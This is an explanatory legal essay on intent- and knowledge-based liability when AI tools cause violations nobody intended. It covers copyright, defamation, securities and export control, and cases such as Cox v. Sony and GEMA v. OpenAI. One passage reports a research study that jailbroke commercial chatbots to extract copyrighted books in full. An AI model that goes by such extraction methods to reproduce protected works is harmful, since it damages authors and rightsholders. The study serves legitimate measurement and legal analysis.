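# Liability rules that depend on intent or knowledge, when AI tools cause violations nobody intended

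## How the law uses mental states, and what changes when software acts

Many legal rules make a person liable only if that person intended a wrong, knew of it or consciously risked it. This condition is called a mental-state requirement, or in criminal law *mens rea*, Latin for a guilty mind. Other rules impose strict liability, which depends on the act, regardless of what the person thought or how careful they were. The difference has become important because AI tools now copy protected works, state falsehoods about people, place trades and pass on controlled technical data without anyone intending it. A claimant or prosecutor who has to prove a state of mind may then find nobody who had it. This problem arises in US copyright, defamation, securities and export control law, and each field places its mental-state requirements differently.

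### The ladder

American criminal law takes its standard vocabulary for mental states from the *Model Penal Code*, a statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote for state legislatures to adopt. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code was meant to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", with four defined terms, in descending order of blame: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

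A driver who steers at a neighbour's bicycle because he wants to wreck it acts purposely. If he is late for work, sees the bicycle lying across the drive and goes over it anyway, he acts knowingly, because he is practically certain he will break it even though he doesn't want to. If it is dark and he reverses without looking, although he remembers that the children next door often leave bicycles there, he acts recklessly, because he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If the thought of bicycles never occurs to him, but a reasonable person would have looked, he is negligent. Speeding is the everyday example of strict liability, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) uses it too. A driver is guilty of speeding even if he didn't know he was over the limit because his speedometer read low.

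The important division is between recklessness and negligence. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a court to determine what the defendant was thinking, whereas negligence is an objective standard that compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, while civil negligence usually requires only ordinary carelessness. If a criminal provision names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It keeps strict liability for minor offences and for other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. New Hampshire adopted much the same scheme. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a person can commit a "violation", the lowest class of offence, without any of the four mental states.

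The law can also treat people as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought a French rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer found none. The US Supreme Court still treated Pentalpha as knowing of the patent, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. This doctrine requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which the Supreme Court rejected because it would have let something close to recklessness count as knowledge. The Model Penal Code requires prosecutors to prove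 less. Awareness of a high probability is enough, even without active avoidance, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

Constructive knowledge is weaker still. It is the "should have known" in "knew or should have known", and it applies to someone who did not actually know. A shopkeeper who buys twenty sealed phones from a stranger in a car park, at a tenth of the usual price, should have known that they were stolen. If he suspects this and tells the seller not to show him the paperwork, he is wilfully blind. A shopkeeper who merely failed to think is negligent, and a rule that requires actual knowledge does not cover him.

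### Why courts ask what a defendant was thinking

The law distinguishes between mental states mostly because they affect blame. Hurting someone on purpose is worse than hurting them through carelessness, and punishment reflects that difference. Under the Code, the grade of an offence can depend on which mental state the prosecutor proves. Courts use the same reasoning to justify treating wilful blindness like knowledge, since a person who deliberately avoids knowing seems as culpable as one who knows.

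The law should also give fair warning, so that people can tell beforehand that what they are about to do is forbidden. Ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defence under the Code, but it becomes one if the state never published the law or otherwise made it reasonably available. Knowledge of the facts has a similar role, because a traveller who does not know there are drugs in the suitcase has no reason to put it down.

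Strict rules may also frighten people away from lawful conduct. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. Under that rule, a bookseller would sell only books he had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with the unlawful ones. A company that cannot read a million answers before its software sends them might likewise withhold lawful ones. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders grant that liability could make AI lawyers and doctors commercially unviable, and add, "We're OK with this outcome." They argue that nothing in the law obliges anyone to accommodate an untrustworthy system. That is a fair reply on behalf of people who get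 bad medical advice, but they give little weight to the useful answers that a cautious company would also withhold.

This last concern applies to AI better than the other two. Nobody can sensibly blame software or give it fair warning, but the companies that sell it respond to the threat of damages.

### Where the knowledge goes missing

The required mental state might belong to the user who prompts the tool, the tool-maker that develops it and offers it to others, or the software itself, but each fails to meet the requirement for a different reason.

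The user often cannot tell that an output is unlawful. Someone who asks for a short poem and receives eight lines of a protected one cannot recognise them without having read the original. Users do know that these tools make mistakes, and Google prints a warning under its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, but this doesn't tell them whether a particular answer is wrong. Even a user who checks the linked sources may be unable to tell. When the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, the linked pages failed to confirm 56% of the *correct* answers written with Google's Gemini 3 model, up from 37% with Gemini 2, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

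Conversely, a tool-maker knows a good deal about its outputs overall but almost nothing about any one of them. In Oumi's test of 4,326 searches, AI Overviews answered 85% correctly with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google says the study has "serious holes". At 91%, a million answers would include about 90,000 wrong ones. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) gives a total of tens of millions of errors an hour, based on more than 5 trillion searches a year. That total is probably too high because it counts every search as producing an AI Overview.

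Most wrong answers, such as a wrong opening time for a museum, break no law. Suppose, for illustration, that one wrong answer in a thousand says something false and damaging about a real person. A million answers then contain about 90 such statements. The tool-maker can be almost certain that some will appear, because the chance of getting none is roughly e<sup>−90</sup> if the errors are independent. Yet the chance that any particular answer is one of the 90 is 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

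A tool-maker that is certain some share of its outputs will break the law, without knowing which, has general knowledge. It has specific knowledge when it knows of a particular violation, typically because the victim has complained. Under the Model Penal Code, a person "knowingly" causes a result if practically certain that their conduct will cause it. This definition does not settle which kind of knowledge counts, because that depends on what the conduct is. A tool-maker meets the definition if the conduct is running the service for a year, but if the conduct is sending one answer, it falls far short of both practical certainty and the "high probability" that wilful blindness requires. In copyright, the Supreme Court has refused to base secondary liability (liability for someone else's violation) on general knowledge alone. It held in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) that "mere knowledge that a service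 will be used to infringe is insufficient", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*.

Tool-makers measure their error rates. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major incorrect claim in 11.6% of answers from gpt-5-main and 4.8% of those from gpt-5-thinking, both now old models. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports factual error rates roughly 60% below those of the model it replaced, on prompts chosen for difficulty rather than to represent ordinary use. One set of those prompts consists of conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. Such a flag begins to turn a tool-maker's general knowledge that its model makes errors into knowledge of a specific one. But the flag may not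 reveal that the answer is also unlawful, and the tool-maker knows of unreported errors only as part of an overall rate.

If liability depends on knowledge, a tool-maker has some reason not to measure how often its tool causes violations. The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to prevent this, but it applies only where the defendant already believes the fact is highly probable, and a probability of one in 11,000 is too low to qualify.

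That leaves the software. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, compare an actor who commits a script to memory with a language model that reproduces part of its training text. The actor does it deliberately. Training treats the passages that a model ends up memorising no differently from the rest, and models "lack intent or feeling". Kingston goes through three ways, due to the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, of fitting a machine into criminal law all the same:

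- The software is an innocent agent, like a dog that its owner sets on someone, and whoever gave the instruction is the offender. With an inadvertent violation, nobody gave that instruction.
- The programmer or user answers for crimes that were a natural and probable consequence of the program. Kingston doubts that this works for offences requiring knowledge when the program had an innocent purpose, though it may work for negligence.
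- The software is itself the offender. This is conceivable for strict offences such as speeding, but it leaves open whom or what a court would punish.

A more recent paper, *Operational Agency* (2026), uses a system's objective function, the mathematical target of its training, as a substitute for intent and as evidence of what the developer and the deployer (the business using the tool) had in mind. This could be informative about a trading program built only to maximise profit, but it works badly for language models. Cooper and colleagues point out that training rewards a model for producing text that resembles its training data, although developers are not trying to reproduce that data. Read literally, the objective function would imply that every language model developer intended to copy.

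### Borrowing a mind for a company

Companies, like software, have no minds, so courts have long attributed to them the mental states of the people who work for them. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, describes the main doctrines. Under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), what an employee does and knows on the job counts as the company's own, so if a salesman lies to a customer, the company has lied. The identification doctrine is narrower and counts only what the people who direct the company do and know. The collective knowledge doctrine is broader and combines what different employees know. If one clerk knows that a chemical is on a control list and another knows that the shipment is going to an embargoed country, a court can find that the company knew of the violation even though neither clerk did.

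All of these require a person who holds at least part of the knowledge. When a chatbot writes a false sentence about a stranger, no employee has chosen the words, read them or heard of the stranger, so there is no partial knowledge to combine. The staff do know the error rate, which means a court must again consider general knowledge.

Attributing an AI tool's act to a company is fairly easy, but attributing a state of mind is harder. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour, the airline argued that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost. The customer's claim was based on carelessness, so he did not have to prove what anyone at the airline knew. Schneier and Sanders generalise from the case that a company should answer for its AI as it would for a human writer. Even if courts agree, the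 victim gets only the claim they would have had if a human had written the statement. A US senator who sues a newspaper for defamation has to prove actual malice, which means that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An honest mistake by a reporter is not enough, and if a chatbot takes the reporter's place, all of its mistakes look like honest ones.

Perrier would redefine what it is for a company to know something, so that a company knows a fact if it could have established it quickly and reliably. Each search procedure available to the company gets a score,

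s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ),

where T is the expected time the procedure takes, τ is a reference time suited to the context, and ε is the chance of error across retrieval, generation and checking. The best available procedure sets the company's score, and above some threshold the company counts as knowing. With a reference time of one hour, a database query that takes a second and errs 5% of the time scores 0.95. A month's search through paper files with the same error rate scores about 0.001. The formula captures something real, namely that ignorance is a poorer excuse when the answer was a second away. But it measures what a company could have found out, which is constructive knowledge with a number attached, and everything depends on a threshold that the formula does not supply. Nor does a fast query help if nobody has a reason to run it, and who would think to ask whether the chatbot had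 defamed a person unknown to the company?

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would stop looking for a state of mind and ask instead whether the people behind the tool took reasonable care. Parts of existing law already impose liability without proof of a mental state. Direct copyright infringement requires no proof of intent, as Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) notes, while indirect infringement does. US export regulators can also fine a company for an unlawful export that nobody there knew about. The table gives a simplified version of the US position. "Scienter" is the mental state for securities fraud: intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. "Wilful" means at least that defendants knew what they were doing, and under some statutes that they also knew it was unlawful. The entry for contributory copyright liability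 follows the holding given in SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

| Field | Civil | Criminal | Secondary (someone else's violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | **Strict** for direct infringement | Wilful infringement | Contributory: intent, shown by inducing infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Vicarious: no knowledge needed if the defendant profits from the infringement and could control it |
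| Defamation | Public figures must prove actual malice; private individuals usually negligence | Rare; actual malice, at least for criticism of officials | Distributors such as bookshops: knew or had reason to know. Online, a federal statute (Section 230) often bars the claim |
| Securities fraud and manipulation | Scienter; negligence is enough for some claims that only the regulator can bring | Wilful violation | Knowingly or recklessly helping a fraud; the regulator can sue, investors cannot |
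| Export control | **Strict** | Wilful violation | Knowledge of the violation, including awareness of a high probability, for those who go on to deal in the item |

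## The user whose AI tool copies a protected work

Liability for direct copyright infringement is strict, so a user can infringe by publishing an AI tool's output without knowing that it copies a protected work. Suppose a freelance writer asks a chatbot for a twelve-line poem about a robin in the snow and publishes the result in a garden centre's December newsletter. Eight of the lines match, almost word for word, lines in a sixteen-line poem that she has never seen and that its author registered with the US Copyright Office years earlier. Architects run the same risk. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports a warning from experts that AI-generated plans could infringe if they mimic existing designs.

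### Copying without knowing it

If the poet sues in the United States, he has to prove that he owns a valid copyright, which his registration largely establishes, and that the freelancer copied original parts of his poem. The factual question is whether the freelancer's words came from the poem. Witnesses are rare, so courts infer copying from access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the earlier work, together with similarities that point to copying. If two texts are so alike that coincidence is implausible, many courts don't require separate proof of access. The legal question, called substantial similarity, is how much protected expression ended up in the new work. Anyone may write about a robin in the snow, but eight lines are half of the poet's poem, so the freelancer would probably lose on this point.

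A defendant who created the work independently has a complete defence, however close the match. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who by some magic composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" afresh, without ever having known it, would be its author. For most of copyright's history, showing that a writer didn't know a poem was as good as showing independent creation, since she had no means of copying it. With a chatbot, a user can copy a work she doesn't know. The freelancer did not know the poem, yet its words may have reached her newsletter through the model's training data.

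The poet will therefore argue that the training data supplies the access that the freelancer lacked. There is some precedent for relying on indirect access. In *Gaste v. Kaiserman* (1988), a French songwriter claimed that the hit "Feelings" copied an obscure song of his from the 1950s. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour because the jury could infer that the composer of "Feelings" had come across the song through his own publisher. The objection is that large models train on so much of the public web that almost every plaintiff could meet the access requirement this way.

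That worry is a good reason to demand close similarity when the only access is through training data, but a weak reason to ignore the training data altogether. Access matters only as evidence that the words came from the plaintiff's work, and if the poem was in the training data and the tool reproduced half of it, the words very probably came from the poem. The freelancer would also struggle to prove independent creation, because she would have to show that the poem was absent from the training data, and only the tool-maker has those records.

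The user's ignorance is no defence to liability. In *Buck v. Jewell-LaSalle* (1931), a Kansas City hotel relayed radio programmes to its guests' rooms, and the station played songs without a licence. The hotel could not know in advance what the station would broadcast, but the Supreme Court held that intention to infringe "is not essential under the Act". It compared the hotel to someone who hires an orchestra, lets the musicians choose the programme, and is still liable for what they play. Later rulings and a new statute changed what counts as performing a broadcast, but infringement still does not require intent. A person who asks a chatbot for twelve lines is in much the same position as the person who hires the orchestra.

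The best-known case of unwitting copying concerns George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the judge accepted that Harrison had not deliberately copied the tune of the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine", but held him liable because he had heard the song and subconsciously reproduced it. An appeals court agreed in 1983. A copyist can therefore be liable without being aware of copying. But Harrison had heard the original, and the hotel case is a closer precedent for a defendant who never came across it.

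### What innocence is worth

The freelancer's state of mind starts to matter when the court decides how much he owes. A copyright owner can claim actual losses and the infringer's profits, which for one newsletter poem may be only a small licence fee. An owner who registered the work in time, usually before the infringement began, can choose statutory damages instead, and these make small cases expensive. Section 504(c) of the copyright statute, in the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), sets them per work infringed, so the award does not multiply with the number of subscribers. The last column of the table assumes that the freelancer did this every month for a year, each time with a poem by a different author.

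| Tier | What someone must prove | One poem | Twelve poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | The freelancer proves that she was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that she was infringing | As little as $200 | As little as $2,400 |
| Ordinary | The poet proves infringement | $750 to $30,000 | $9,000 to $360,000 |
| Wilful | The poet also proves that the infringement was wilful | Up to $150,000 | Up to $1.8 million |

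If all twelve poems came from one anthology, a court might make a single award, because the parts of a compilation count as one work.

Proving complete innocence saves her $550 a poem at the bottom of the range. According to the legislative notes in the US Code, Congress limited this saving by keeping a realistic minimum, to preserve the deterrent effect and to stop infringers from escaping just because the plaintiff could not disprove their claim of innocence. Innocence has more effect higher in the range, where the judge or jury can choose any figure between $750 and $30,000. Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law* quotes an appeals court that listed the infringer's state of mind, "whether wilful, knowing, or merely innocent", among the factors in that choice.

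The innocent tier also requires more than honest ignorance. "No reason to believe" is a constructive-knowledge test, and the freelancer presumably knows that chatbots sometimes reproduce their training data. If that general knowledge were enough, no user of an AI tool could ever qualify. The statutory wording points to the particular acts that infringed, so the better reading is that she needs a reason to suspect this poem. A court might still expect her to have put a distinctive line into a search engine, which takes a minute. If she did and found nothing, she has a good claim to innocence. (Ayres and Balkin would go further for tool-makers and give those that take reasonable precautions a fair-use safe harbour.)

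A copyright notice can make the innocent tier unavailable. The Copyright Alliance, an advocacy group for copyright owners, says there can be no innocent infringement where the work carries a proper notice. Section 401(d) is narrower, because the notice must appear on published copies to which the defendant "had access". Courts have read those words broadly. In *Maverick v. Harper* (2010), a teenager had shared 37 songs online as files that carried no notice. A federal appeals court held that the notices on CDs in shops were enough, and her damages rose from $7,400 to $27,750. Justice Alito dissented from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case, doubting that a rule about notices on physical copies applied to downloads.

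Under the appeals court's reading, the freelancer loses the $200 floor if the poet's book carried a notice and any bookshop stocked the book. If a court holds her liable by treating the model's access to the poem in its training data as her own, the poet can argue that the freelancer also had access to the notice printed beside it. Accepting that argument would be harsh, since the notice rule exists to penalise people who ignored a warning, and nobody showed her one.

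Wilfulness is unlikely on these facts, at least until the poet writes to her. If she then leaves the poem on the website, she does so with specific knowledge, and the $150,000 ceiling becomes relevant. An order to take the poem down requires no particular mental state.

### The missing author's name

The chatbot left out the poet's name, which could support a separate claim. Section 1202(b), part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects "copyright management information", such as a title, an author's name or the terms of a licence. It forbids intentionally removing this information, and distributing a work knowing that someone has removed it without permission. The defendant must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that this will enable or conceal an infringement. Statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

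The freelancer faces little risk under this provision. She never saw a name, so she didn't remove one and doesn't know that one is missing. The provision matters much more to tool-makers. If every output without attribution were a violation, a million outputs would cost them at least $2.5 billion.

Programmers brought such a claim against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two coding tools the companies had trained on millions of projects stored on GitHub. They said the tools reproduced their code without attribution. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, notes that the programmers relied on section 1202 alone and did not claim that the new code infringed their copyright. Many courts had confined the section to identical copies, reasoning that nobody can remove information from a work that never contained it.

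In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the companies on much the same theory. Miller (2026) held for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that the tools remove nothing from a copy of an existing work, because they create new works that never contained the management information. The panel accepted, however, that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. Six months earlier, Bersh (2026) had described section 1202 in *Beyond Infringement* as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its management information too, a reading that would have given the programmers a strong case. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on EFF's behalf as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

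The ruling leaves open whether a company violates section 1202 by stripping names and licences from works while assembling its training data. The programmers had forfeited that argument, so the panel did not consider it. The argument fits the statute better, since someone at the company may have decided to delete the information. In 2025, a New York judge let the news site The Intercept pursue such a claim against OpenAI. The second kind of knowledge remains an obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California judge found that the training was fair use and concluded that there was therefore no infringement to conceal. In August 2026, another California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim over training images but allowed the artist to amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

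### How often models reproduce protected text

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the freelancer's accident in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. Their basic test gives a model 50 tokens of a book (word fragments, adding up to fewer than 40 words) and computes the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some of them entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it will generate almost the whole book.

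Exact matching misses copies with small changes, but a copy with a comma out of place still infringes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore describes a search for the most likely continuations within a few edits of the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, while the probability of a version within five edits was at least 0.863. A single version, one edit away from Fitzgerald's text, accounted for 0.628 of that. Larger models copied more, with the extraction rate for *Gatsby* rising from 1.21% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 20.91% in the 70-billion version. Even the largest had memorised very little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. Both novels are out of copyright in the United States, so these copies do not infringe copyright there.

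Commercial chatbots have filters and training meant to stop them from reproducing protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of four models, all now old, on fourteen books. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Using a jailbreak (a prompt altered to get past the model's refusals), they extracted two whole books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced roughly three quarters of the Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. In most experiments, the output matched the book for part of the first chapter and then diverged. The researchers usually ran the procedure only once per book, so they call their results a loose lower bound on what can be extracted from those fourteen books, and they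 draw no conclusion about books in general.

The three studies do not measure how often ordinary requests produce infringing text. That rate is the probability that a request leads the model into a passage it has memorised, multiplied by the probability that the model then reproduces the passage. The studies estimate the second probability by giving the model the book's own words, which the freelancer did not do. The first probability is presumably small for a request about a robin in the snow, and the 20.91% is not an estimate of her chance of infringing.

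The low rate should reassure her only partly, for two reasons. The 50-token unit of measurement is tiny beside a novel but a large part of a short poem. Models also tend to memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, and not all of these are famous. A user who receives the opening of *1984* may recognise it, but a greeting-card verse or minor song lyric can appear on hundreds of websites and still be unfamiliar to a particular freelancer, who then has no warning that it was copied. A low rate makes a lawsuit less likely, but it doesn't affect her liability once the eight matching lines are in her newsletter.

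### Who makes the copy

The freelancer may think that the chatbot's provider did the copying. American courts address this with the volitional-conduct test, under which a direct infringer must have caused the copy. Despite its name, the test concerns causation, and the defendant need not have meant to infringe. It goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), where a judge held that an internet provider did not directly infringe merely because its computers automatically stored a subscriber's unlawful posts. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), an appeals court held that when a cable company ran a remote video recorder on its own machines, the customer who pressed record made the copy.

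A provider will say that its chatbot is the same kind of machine and that the user presses the button, but a chatbot user may choose much less of what is copied than a cable customer, who picks the programme, or a copy shop customer, who brings the book. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), contrasted the copy shop with a video-on-demand service, which chooses its own content and so can infringe directly. A chatbot falls between the two, because the freelancer chose only a subject and a length, while the provider chose the training data but not this poem for this answer. By the test's logic, the user causes the copy if she pastes in the first page of a novel and jailbreaks the model to get the second. When a bare request for a robin poem returns half of someone else's, the provider contributed nearly everything that infringes.

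Even a ruling against the provider would not release the freelancer from liability, because she published the poem herself, which is a separate act of copying and distribution. The test determines whether the poet can also sue the provider for direct infringement. If he cannot, he must rely on secondary liability, which *Cox v. Sony* has made much harder to prove. A contract may protect the freelancer, since some vendors promise to indemnify users against copyright claims.

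In November 2025, the Munich I Regional Court put the responsibility on the provider, ruling against OpenAI in a suit over nine songs brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists. OpenAI agreed that it had trained its models on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, requests as simple as asking for the refrain of a named song reproduced the lyrics, and the texts were too long and complex for coincidence. The court concluded that the model contained a copy, even though GEMA could not show where the model stored it. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court's holding that both the memorisation and the lyrics in the answers infringe. *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)* (Hitz, 2026) summarises the rule on outputs as making operators liable when simple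 prompts produce full lyrics. This is close to the line that the American causation test suggests. Under German law, as under American law, fault matters at the remedy stage. An owner can obtain an order to stop without proving fault, but damages require intent or negligence.

In July 2026, the same court went further in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about an AI music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in training, in the model, in offering the model and in the outputs, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. *KI-Urteil* (2026) notes that the ruling is not final and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the time.

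An English judge reached a different view of what a model contains. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claims over training and outputs during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that the main remaining copyright claim was for importing or dealing in an article that Stability "knew or had reason to believe" was an infringing copy. English law thus applies a mental-state requirement to dealers but not to whoever makes the copy. The High Court held in November 2025 that an "article" can be intangible, according to Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. The claim still failed because the judge found that Stable Diffusion does not store the images it was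 trained on.

The Freelance describes the Munich rulings as directly contradicting the English one. They do conflict on the law, but the evidence also differed. GEMA had shown that the model reproduced particular lyrics in its output, while Getty had no equivalent finding to rely on. Cooper and Lemley's measurements suggest that a model can contain a copy of one work but not another, in which case a court would have to decide work by work.

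Getty's appeal is about the meaning of "infringing copy". *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* sets out Getty's argument that a model is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave permission because the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, the knowledge requirement will become important. A ruling that such models are infringing copies would itself give every British dealer in them a reason to believe that they are.

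The EU's highest court may settle the German side of the dispute in *Like Company v. Google*, which began when a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's Gemini chatbot was reusing its articles. The publisher's example was a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini's summary added a special pool, with dimensions, that the article did not mention. The claim concerns a special right of press publishers rather than copyright itself. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the judges on the claim in November but does not bind them.

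In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar thinks a chatbot answer can infringe if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the provider responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter the reuse credibly and effectively. The second condition resembles negligence. Under it, a provider's precautions could decide whether it is liable at all, whereas in the United States the freelancer's precautions can only reduce what she pays.

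## Cox v. Sony and the makers of tools that others use to infringe

A copyright owner who cannot show that a tool-maker copied a work can still try to hold the tool-maker liable for its users' copying. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made that much harder in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers, some of whom used it to share music illegally. Suing individual infringers had done little to stop them, so Sony and other music companies sued Cox.

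### A billion dollars for doing too little

The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software traces an illegal upload or download to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, or more than 200 a day. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, and could terminate a subscriber's service after 13 notices. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Cox said the system had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Sony replied that Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in a period when it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

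In 2019, a jury held Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). The legal maximum was about $1.5 billion. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory liability. It held that a company is liable if it supplies a product knowing that the customer will use it to infringe. Under that rule, once Cox received a notice about a connection, it had to act or risk liability for later infringement on that connection.

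All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that contributory liability requires proof that the provider "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
- **A tailored service:** the service is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses".

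Cox had done neither. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it does not satisfy the test. The test is narrower than the usual legal meaning of intent, which includes acting while nearly certain that a result will follow. After several notices about one house, Cox could be nearly certain that somebody there would infringe again, but that no longer matters for contributory copyright liability.

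### Where the two routes come from

The tailored-service route comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. People could use it to record a programme and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, or to copy programmes and sell them. A lower court had found that infringement was the recorder's major or most conspicuous use. The Court still ruled for Sony, because the recorder was *capable* of substantial lawful use.

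The inducement rule comes from *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Two file-sharing companies had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to install filters, and relied on revenue that grew with use. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for promoting their software as a tool for infringement. It added that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

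Lower courts had also recognised a third route, under which a defendant was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority has seemingly rejected this standard, which would have been the obvious basis for a claim against an AI tool-maker. In December 2025, a New York judge applied a version to OpenAI that required only "actual or constructive knowledge", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025). Under that version, a tool-maker could be liable for infringement it didn't know about but should have.

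Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new test. She pointed out that *Grokster* had expressly left room for other kinds of fault-based liability, and that the majority never explained why only two remained. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what the defendant knew. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable for the shooting even if they didn't want it.

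Under Sotomayor's approach, Cox escaped liability because it did not know who was infringing. A notice identified only the internet connection, and the infringer might have been a teenager, a lodger or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Many AI tool-makers do have that knowledge, since a company that runs a chatbot for registered users can usually tell which account sent a prompt and what came back. Sotomayor's approach could therefore make an AI company liable where Cox was not, whereas under the majority's test that knowledge makes no difference.

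### What is left of the safe harbour

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act gives internet providers a defence, called a safe harbour, if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sony argued that Congress would hardly have created this defence if knowingly serving infringers were lawful anyway. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences but no new liability, and that it forbids courts from holding a failure to qualify for the defence against a provider.

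Sotomayor thought this made the safe harbour obsolete. An internet provider could now, without becoming liable, sign up a customer who said that another provider had cut him off for years of piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. It also doesn't help providers that encourage infringement, since they can hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against it.

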